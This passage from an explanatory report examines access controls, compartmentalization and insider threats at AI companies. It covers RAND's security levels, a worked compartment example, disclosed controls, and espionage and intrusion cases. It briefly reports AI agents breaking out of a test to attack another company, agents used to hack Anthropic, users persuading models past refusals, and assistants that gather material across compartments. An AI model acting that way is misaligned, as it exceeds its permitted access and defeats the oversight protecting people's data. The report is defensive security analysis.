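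Lisa Thiergart, one of its leaders, doubted that the government's methods would carry over. In her May 2025 talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she said that the "extreme information compartmentalization" of government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also thought that US clearances took too long for the industry and that AI companies couldn't replace their many technical staff who weren't US citizens. She informally estimated that most leading companies were then finishing SL2 or moving into SL3.

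Less than a year later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which nonetheless borrows a good deal from SCI. It sorts every job at a company into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to "custodians" of the weights. All staff fill out a private version of the government questionnaire that Karen Holt completed for her clearance, though a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. For the top two levels, vetting staff also interview the candidate and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

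Obligations increase in the same way. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must authorize any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider this rule especially important because private vetting is weak. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.

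The draft limits the burden on research by applying its strictest controls only to the weights. Software that needs direct access to the weights runs in "weight enclaves", which allow only tested, digitally signed code and no interactive coding. Researchers can try out new code on a larger network outside the enclaves. That network is still cut off from the internet, and its users must work in rooms built to an adapted version of the SCIF standard. The company accredits these rooms itself, through its chief security officer.

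The draft also allows only custodians to enter those rooms without an escort, which could undo much of this saving. Read literally, the rule means that a researcher who works on the larger network every day must either become a custodian or be escorted by one all day. A company with hundreds of such researchers would need hundreds of custodians, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small group trusted with the weights.

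The effort may also come too late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI companies on their present course will probably automate much of their research before they reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to speed up the effort, with personnel security among its main needs. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's group is building mock SL5 data centers with AI companies. Measurements from these could eventually replace some of the estimates.

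*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes clearance-like systems inside AI companies and strict use of need to know. But its explanation of need to know begins with the rule that a person's clearance should match or exceed the sensitivity of the information. This rule is the clearance test, which Holt passed each time the security officer turned her away. A company that adopted only this rule could give every well-vetted engineer access to everything.

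### Secrets that pass in conversation

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The new levels supplement those for weights, partly because someone who studies a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights.

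Research insights can be worth as much as model weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one model that can be used at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. A rival that had learned this method before its publication could have made each of its own models more useful.

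The researchers based their levels mainly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person, and ten more contributed in their own time. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each kind of attack, and whether defenses could prevent it. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale and compared the two sets of scores to find levels that looked too weak or too strict. They also held eight 45-minute interviews, searched the literature, and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

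Their list has 44 ways someone might obtain an insight without permission. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 report, and most of the six new ones exist because a person can overhear, glimpse or remember an insight. The new routes include former employees, strangers who draw a researcher out in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The participants rated recruitment and manipulation of staff as the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, because those routes depend more on a company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

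A company can't keep its insights in one place as it can its weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting insights. The company divides its knowledge so that few people hold all of it, and controls what passes between the divisions. It might separate new model designs from methods of preparing data, or current products from plans for future research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide where to draw the boundaries.

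### Dr. Chen's question at each level

To show how the levels work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invented a company called FrontierOrg. One of its teams has developed a training recipe that produces models as capable as competitors' with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, because her team is deciding which data to collect next.

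With no rules, she asks a colleague on a messaging service. He pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. Afterward, nobody can tell how many copies exist.

At ISL1 the company has secure logins and encrypted, logged messages. These keep out many strangers, but Chen and every other employee can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe. A thief who takes over any one account can read it too.

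Compartments begin at ISL2, as an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen can no longer open the files, so she asks her manager. He or she asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Chen gets her answer without the recipe, and a thief who takes over her account gets only the summary. The protection depends on the team head's judgment, much as it does in ordinary classified work.

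At ISL3 the company writes the boundaries down and enforces them with software. The recipe belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE and Chen's work to one codenamed SUMMIT. Like many government codewords, these reveal nothing about the contents. Each compartment has its own list of authorized people, and everyone on it signs an agreement specific to that compartment. The person in charge of ALPINE has to approve Chen's request, and an ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that omits the techniques. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. If an employee began collecting pieces from many compartments, the pattern of requests could expose him. The monitoring does not rely on colleagues to report what they see, which was the weak point in Jack Teixeira's unit.

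At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't read anything in ALPINE. Two ALPINE staff members must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her as its recipient, and the operating system restricts where she can send any document she bases on it. These controls also limit what a spy on the company's staff can take, and of the ISL4 measures they come closest to addressing an insider like Fuchs.

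Under ISL4, employees also need approval for some foreign travel and must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and security staff may search their bags when they leave. People in the most privileged jobs must take vacations so that a substitute can notice anything irregular. The company may also plant slightly altered versions of its recipes to trace a leak, but an engineer who trusted an altered recipe might waste an expensive training run.

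At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE and can't contact them. Her request goes through administrators who may handle the paperwork but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary in their own building, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to an agreed handover point. Staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one, and may have a cooling-off period before they transfer. They hold government clearances or an equivalent and work in facilities that meet the SCIF standard. They can't work on insights from home, and the company may require them to live on or near the site. These rules apply even in an emergency such as a system failure.

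ISL5 access would go only to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared "U.S. persons", and the company would not routinely share insights with foreign nationals. Thiergart's objection fully applies here, because some of the people who invented the techniques might lose access to them.

Chen gets a summary at every level from ISL2 up, so a thief who takes over only her account gets that summary too. Most of the improvement against this kind of theft therefore comes from the cheapest measure, the informal habit. The higher levels add protection against an attacker who gets around the habit by breaking into the servers, fooling the team head or placing an employee in the company. Whether that added protection is worth a separate building depends on how likely such an attacker is.

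In the example, the summary always contains what Chen needs, but in practice a researcher in ALPINE who has never seen her data may leave out the one condition that matters to her, as army officers did with Oak Ridge. At ISL2 Chen could probably get it with a second message, but at ISL5 each follow-up question has to go through the administrators, the security officer and the handover point again. The example shows what a thief would get at each level but not how many days Chen waits.

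### Where the experts split

The workshop participants largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that companies need fairly elaborate compartments to protect insights, and that employees are one of the main risks, whether they are dishonest or just talkative.

The experts disagreed about physical measures. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence agencies considered them essential against a hostile state. The disagreement is hard to settle with public evidence, because the agencies seldom publish what they have learned about eavesdropping, and successful eavesdropping leaves little for a company to find.

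In the argument over productivity, both sides mostly accepted that strong security would be disruptive and that insights needed strong protection. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. The answer depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable. Some techniques give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before rivals find them independently, and moving a team into a guarded building to protect one of those would make little sense.

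### How far to trust the panel

RAND lists 18 of the 20 participants under security specialties, from hardware to human intelligence, one under AI safety and one under AI research, although some had more than one field. The panel was therefore well equipped to judge how secrets escape, but not how compartments would affect a research team. Its agreement on the value of compartments should count for somewhat less because it included almost no one who would have to work inside them. The 2024 interviews were better balanced, since 18 of the 32 experts worked or had worked at AI companies.

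The scores also measure opinion, and do so fairly coarsely. If nine out of ten raters say an attack is feasible, it gets a high score, even if all nine think it would rarely work. The researchers' comparison of attack and defense scores shows where experts felt a level was too weak, but nobody tested an ISL3 compartment by trying to steal an insight through it, or timed a team before and after it adopted one. A company that met every ISL4 measure could say it had done what a panel recommended, but not how much it had reduced the chance of theft.

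The two RAND reports support each other less than they appear to. They share two authors, including Sella Nevo, and the second panel started from the first report's classes of attacker and most of its list of attacks. A new group without that list might have found other attacks or ranked these differently. The workshop's ground rules kept remarks anonymous, which probably made participants franker but prevents outsiders from checking who held which view.

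The panel's judgment has independent support on two points. The cases in section 3 support its concern about trusted employees, and the size of a weights file makes central storage practical. The estimates of burden have much less support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to impose a noticeable one, and the top two levels to change how a company operates. They give no figures, and the disagreements at the workshop suggest that the participants would not have agreed on any.

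## Observed practice: who can reach weights and secrets at AI companies

Almost everything the public knows about access inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves or from security incidents. The companies write mostly about how they guard weights, while the incidents that reporters and prosecutors have uncovered mostly involve code, documents and conversations.

### What the companies say about weights

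In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company compartmented its "compute multipliers", techniques that get more out of the same computing power, by limiting knowledge of each one to the people who needed it. Only a very small number of employees could then leak all of them, though a larger number could leak one. He compared the arrangement to those of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. The arrangement covered algorithmic insights, not who could copy a model.

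Anthropic's May 2025 report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on access to model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on the company's own scale, separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Two people must authorize access to the weights, employees' computers run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called the data limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

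A week before that report, Anthropic revised the list of threats ASL-3 must protect against, leaving out "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access, which covers almost the same people as an access list. Two-party authorization still hinders such insiders, but the company did not claim that its controls would stop them. The policy also left out insiders working for a state, so both exclusions would have applied to Klaus Fuchs.

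Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published risk reports and a "roadmap" of goals, and the company publicly grades its own progress toward them. One goal is to keep central records of all essential AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or by the AI models themselves. After the Ames case, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a similar system to the CIA, but its automated record would have covered only who had access to what. Anthropic's goal is weaker evidence than a control already in operation, and outsiders will have to wait for the company's grades to learn about its progress.

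OpenAI gave the fullest account of its controls on research weights in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person has to approve access to the storage accounts that hold the weights, and that access can expire on a set date. The research network can send traffic only to approved destinations. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on computers with no live internet connection. OpenAI made this change to contain the models after a group of its AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face, but it also makes it harder for a person to steal files by sending them out.

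Google DeepMind's public account of who can reach its model weights became less specific over time. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, described its security levels partly by who could access the weights. At one level, nobody outside the core research team could access them alone, with exceptions only for a business need. Revisions in 2025 replaced these descriptions with references to RAND's security levels, starting at about SL2 and rising for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders can learn how much protection the company thinks a dangerous model should have, but very little about who can access the weights today.

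Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) restricts access to models according to their risk. If a model would substantially help someone carry out one of the catastrophes the framework lists, Meta keeps it within a core research team. If the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe, Meta stops development and limits access to "a small number of experts". It promises to prevent theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has often published the weights of models below those thresholds.

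The most detailed public rules on unreleased weights come from the European Union. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. A company that signs agrees to the following measures for unreleased weights, or to others that achieve the same goal:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores them
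- access only for the software and people that require it, with an audit of those permissions at least every six months
- alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights, or might reasonably obtain that access
- fewer people with access through interfaces that do not resist copying

The code's list of software and people resembles Larkfield's access list in section 4, which could also include programs. The code sets no maximum number of people, so a company that cut access from 900 people to 800 would have complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator learns things about these arrangements that the public doesn't.

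### Read-ins and a shared repository at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying largely on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had started limiting sensitive projects to small groups, a practice staff called "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss the work in shared offices only with colleagues who had been read in to the project. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had rooms that opened with a fingerprint and kept some technology on offline machines. "Read in" and "tent" are both terms from government secrecy.

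A company can guard its new projects this way while leaving its older material open to almost everyone. A Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November 2026 suggests that OpenAI did so for years. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

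OpenAI disputed how much this exposed. It said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo did not contain all its code, critical details of its models, or the weights. Both accounts can be true because training code can reveal good techniques without containing any weights. Access to the monorepo would therefore mainly expose algorithmic insights. The public cannot check what OpenAI left out of it.

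A shared repository lets an engineer who improves one component find every program that uses it and fix them all at once, and it lets a new employee learn how the whole system fits together. Splitting it up would mean deciding who needs each of thousands of components. Many large software companies use shared repositories for these reasons, and most of these companies store little there that a foreign government would badly want.

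Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their work, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. The concerns had reached the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of the employees who raised them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

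According to two of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, has since taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August 2026 he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If that single source is right, the move took those engineers away from maintaining products or building new ones. It also suggests that OpenAI did not already have tight compartments, since it would hardly have needed so many people to build them if it had.

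### Two insiders

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the supercomputing data centers where the company trains AI models. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that, according to the indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal account about three years later. Over roughly a year he uploaded more than 500 files while secretly working for two AI companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google learned of the uploads in December 2023, and an investigator confronted him. He said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Within days he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information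 on behalf of China.

His job was to build software for those data centers, so he would probably have stayed on any sensible access list for at least some of the material. The monitoring of what he did with it failed. His files described how to build and run the machines that train models, and no one accused him of taking weights. Documents like these are small enough to pass unnoticed under a limit on outgoing traffic that would catch a terabyte of weights.

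Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building three times so that he would appear to be there. Entry records show only that a card was used, so a company that relies on them to reconstruct who was near a secret needs a second check at the door to confirm who is carrying the card.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The Associated Press reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* that security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. Alfozan, a Saudi national, was an engineering lead who had worked at OpenAI since 2025. After finding the device, the company put a camera in the room, which had not had one. According to the FBI, that camera filmed him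 entering and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and his case was still before a court in December 2026.

Prosecutors charged the engineer only with using a device to intercept, or try to intercept, spoken conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* noted that the complaint did not accuse him of spying, although the Director of National Intelligence had implied that the case affected national security. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They argued that recording the meetings was a crime whether he did it to help himself, a foreign government or both.

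Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, says a Saudi engineer at OpenAI secretly made more than 160 hours of recordings of dozens of meetings, at least one of them between OpenAI and a foreign government. His purpose is still unclear. His lawyers described him as an overly curious tinkerer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported that prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later they said there was trade-secret material on his computer. As an engineering lead, he might have had such material for his job, so its presence alone proves little.

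The judge ordered Alfozan held in October, but ruled in late November that Alfozan could be released on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before him. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that ruling, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing on the request was set for December 3. The trial was due to start on January 20, though Alfozan's lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

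OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he did not need to, because a recorder in a meeting room captures secrets that executives say aloud, such as research results and product plans, which file permissions cannot protect. SCI rules made Karen Holt leave her phone at the door of the SCIF for the same reason. Apparently, a television in an OpenAI conference room had an open port and nobody regularly looked behind it, although Antena 3 reported that a routine check found the device within days.

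### Three intrusions that reached the chat

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal chat and took details about its GPT-4 model. The public record shows no arrest. OpenAI said the intruder saw only channels open to the whole company, which would mean that every employee had access to those details. In an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion.

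The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and that the accounts led them to internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said that it had taken steps against similar attacks. The intrusion shows the risk of a shared repository. When a single login opens the technical details of many projects, an outsider needs to fool or hack only one careless employee.

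Cathedral, a security company founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's systems that autumn under a program in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Cathedral's staff tried for several days without success, and that its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said it had found meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages in which Anthropic employees discussed the company's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which cited The Washington Post.

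Anthropic described narrower access, limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems and some customer contact details, and said that Cathedral reached neither source code nor weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Each side has a financial interest in its own account, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

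OpenAI and Anthropic both say that nobody reached model weights in any of the three episodes, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. The evidence suggests that know-how was reached, however. A single message about why a training run failed can save a rival weeks, and a chat service holds thousands of such messages in searchable form, with more members added whenever someone needs to be kept informed. РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 had publicly criticized the company for using ordinary messaging services such as Slack for critical work.

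The companies have responded largely by inviting more attacks on their own systems. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduced OpenAI's announcement of November 3 that Cathedral would test its defenses next, and that it would pay up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. Such tests are good at finding access that someone left open by mistake, but they do little about a channel with 2,000 legitimate members, because that access is working as the company intended.

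### An assistant that can read everything

An AI tool was another route across the company's internal boundaries in Alfozan's case. Prosecutors said that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool that employees use in their work, about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. They said he asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages. The tool also answered questions about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, a UA.News article that relays Fortune's reporting, mentions access to a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs".

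Suppose Larkfield divides its research into 20 compartments, with 31 of its 620 employees on each access list. An outsider who takes over one employee's account can read one compartment. Larkfield then installs an AI assistant and, to make it useful, gives it its own account, which can read all 20. If the assistant uses everything it can read to answer any employee, all 620 employees can get information from every compartment, and so can an outsider with one stolen account. The official lists still show 31 names each. Edward Snowden's fellow administrators were also missing from the lists for material they could read, but there were a limited number of them, and they had to know where to look.

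Larkfield can fix the worst of this by extending the limit it already puts on its agents, so that the assistant searches with the permissions of whoever is asking. A question from someone outside a compartment then returns nothing from inside it. This works only as well as the underlying permissions. If every programmer may open the whole monorepo, the assistant can follow the rules and still show any of them everything in it. OpenAI's repository was dense and complicated, which may have discouraged some intruders, but AI agents can now sort through it. Obscurity had been working as an unofficial compartment, and AI agents removed it without anyone having to approve the change. The published accounts of Alfozan's queries fit this pattern. They describe him being able to ask Codex for material in a sentence, with no claim that it opened anything he could not have opened himself.

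Harmless facts can also become sensitive in combination. A visitor's name, a room's capacity and an executive's calendar each reveal little to an employee, but together they show which room to record and when. Under the Obama administration's 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something the separate items do not. Compiling such a list by hand takes intent and effort, but an AI assistant does it as part of its ordinary service, and a permission check on each file will approve every step.

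Answers need labels too. By the writing rule in Bell and LaPadula's model, text that draws on several compartments belongs to all of them:

compartments of the answer = compartments of source 1 ∪ compartments of source 2 ∪ …

The sign ∪ means "everything in either". Suppose a Larkfield manager asks the assistant for a planning memo, and it uses one file from the DATA compartment and one from CHIPS. The memo's label is {DATA} ∪ {CHIPS} = {DATA, CHIPS}, so only people on both lists may read it. If 4 of the 31 people on one list are also on the other, the memo has four readers. The manager will want to send it to 15 people, and somebody will propose an exception. Companies buy these assistants largely to combine what different teams know, so strict labels would take away much of what they paid for.

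Filtering stops working if the company trains the assistant on its internal documents, because their contents become part of the assistant's weights, where a program can't check file permissions. Training can also teach the assistant to refuse certain questions, but users have repeatedly persuaded models to answer anyway. A company that wants compartments has to keep compartmented material out of the training data and have the assistant look it up, with a permission check, each time someone asks.

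An assistant can log every question it is asked, whereas asking a friend about another team's work at lunch leaves no record. Alfozan's questions to the assistant ended up in court filings. But a log limits the harm only if someone reads it in time, and OpenAI said it identified him by studying the recorder, not by noticing his questions.

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* described plans for a single system that would monitor AI agents and block harmful actions as they happen. By November 2026 the company said it monitored every internal deployment of its frontier models in which the model uses tools. This monitoring is aimed mainly at model misbehavior. It may focus less on cases where a well-behaved model helps an employee who has no need to know. Detecting those cases would require information about what each person is working on, much like what Holt's security officer had.

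The same ability is useful for defense. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has AI models search its systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. A security office that reviews access once a year would struggle to do this across thousands of accounts. But a program with access to every permission can also identify the accounts most useful to a thief, so its findings need their own short access list. The AI that Anthropic wants to run over its central records would need the same restriction.

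### The SCI elements beside the public evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not publish how many people can copy their weights. Meta comes closest by promising a "small number of experts", but that promise covers a kind of model the company might build in the future. Publishing a total would not identify anyone, though an intelligence service would learn how many people it could target. The US government keeps its compartment lists secret but has published the total number of clearance holders, which is in the millions.

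The table separates what companies have said from what reporters, courts and intruders have revealed. An empty cell means that no public evidence exists, though the company may well have the measure without disclosing it.

| SCI element | What companies say | What others have found |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | OpenAI: more than one person approves access to weight storage. Anthropic: two people authorize access to weights. EU code: signatories authorize only required people and software | Reuters: anyone with code access at OpenAI could see details of many unrelated projects |
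| Read-in | Anthropic: only people who need a technique learn it (2023) | Financial Times: at OpenAI, only staff with a read-in could discuss the o1 project in shared offices |
| Separate agreement | Nothing public on agreements for a single project or for weights | Nothing public |
| Facility | OpenAI: training on computers cut off from the internet | Financial Times: fingerprint-locked rooms at OpenAI. FBI: a recorder in an executive conference room |
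| Audit | EU code: review of permissions at least every six months. OpenAI: AI models search for excessive permissions | Google noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, after he had copied files for about a year |
| Read-out | OpenAI: access can expire on a set date | Nothing public on debriefings |

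## Measured effects: what secrecy costs science and intelligence work

AI companies publish almost nothing about how much their access limits slow their own research. Economists have measured the harm from secrecy in other fields, mostly with patents. Patents publicly list the earlier patents they build on, so researchers can count these citations to estimate how many later inventions didn't happen because an earlier one was kept secret.

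### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress renewed the US patent office's First World War power to order inventions kept secret. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Applicants needed permission to disclose their inventions and had no right of appeal. Four government agencies advised on the orders, and a recommendation from one was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers tended to "play it safe" and leave an order in force.

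In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found 8,475 of these applications in government archives and followed the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. He couldn't compare them directly with other patents because reviewers had picked out the important inventions. Secret patents eventually drew more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

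Gross used the end of the program instead. Officials canceled nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same class and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them grew with the length of the secrecy. For owners without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by patents that followed within three or four years, and it faded after that, so a round of early improvements seems never to have been made.

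Gross found no effect on citations by the company that owned the secret patent, so this estimate measures the loss of citations from outsiders.

The larger the share of a firm's wartime patent applications under secrecy orders, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government research contract reacted most. Gross also searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the gap had closed. These results measure lost markets and lost incentives to continue, rather than lost communication among a firm's own scientists.

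The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the study misses the earliest follow-up inventions. Firms may also have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Gross doubts this, because in that case large firms should have reacted more than small ones.

The orders seem to have kept the technology out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped in both other patents and books. But this test can detect only publication, so it would have missed Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow. Gross also left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his sample.

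### Secrecy orders since 1951

The patent office still issues secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, though far fewer than it once did. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, about one in 5,000. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the study looked at citations to the older patents that the secret ones had built on. It compared older patents whose improvements the government made secret with others of the same class and year whose improvements were published normally. The patents being compared had the same number of citations when the improvements were filed, and the study counted the citations each older patent received afterward. The main sample had 505 patents with secret improvements and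 1,244 with published ones, and covered only secrecy orders that lasted more than three years.

Before the orders, patents in both groups had an average of 2.81 citations. While the orders lasted, those with a secret improvement gained 2.33 more and the others 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated a shortfall of 1.354 citations and compared it with the average for the whole sample:

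1.354 ÷ 3.313 = 0.41, or 41 percent.

The same shortfall is about 36 percent when measured against the comparison group's 3.72 alone. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave 29 percent. When the researchers counted patents with similar text instead of citations, the drop was about a quarter. A range of 25 to 40 percent is therefore safer than the headline figure. The gap had not closed five years after publication.

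As a check, they repeated the analysis for orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. They expected this because the patent office then published nothing until it granted a patent, usually after about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public.

This study too measures the loss to outsiders, since it excludes citations by a patent's own owner. Citations fell by a little over a quarter of the average among firms doing research for the Defense Department, and by about 70 percent among all other firms. Defense contractors may have heard about the secret work through other channels, though the study cannot test this.

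The government chose which inventions to hide, and matching can only partly correct for that. The researchers also cannot see inventions that firms kept as trade secrets. The larger drop among firms outside defense, which had less reason to expect secrecy orders, suggests that secrecy reduced invention as well as patenting.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

When the First World War began, foreign journals arrived late or not at all and international conferences stopped. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted colleagues from Germany and its partners. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to study researchers who suddenly lost access to other people's best work. They listed the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 and collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

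The share of citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer results rather than unwilling to cite an enemy.

The researchers then compared fields within a country. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other side, while American biologists had relied mostly on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, losing access to the top 1 percent of research did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent. The number of papers fell most among the most productive scientists, partly because scientists who publish little cannot publish much less.

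The war could have reduced output in other ways, so the researchers checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. Leaving out chemists, who worked most on weapons, did not change the results.

This study measures what happens to the excluded researchers' own work, which the patent studies do not. Dr. Chen, in RAND's fictional company, is in a similar position when she can't open another team's files, but she can request a summary. The biochemists had nobody to ask, and their isolation lasted more than a decade. A study of university papers also can't show how a single organization would adapt.

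### Need to know and need to share

The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed the harm of withholding secrets from colleagues who already had clearances. In early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and it soon learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put the two men, who were both among the hijackers, on the government's watchlist until August 2001.

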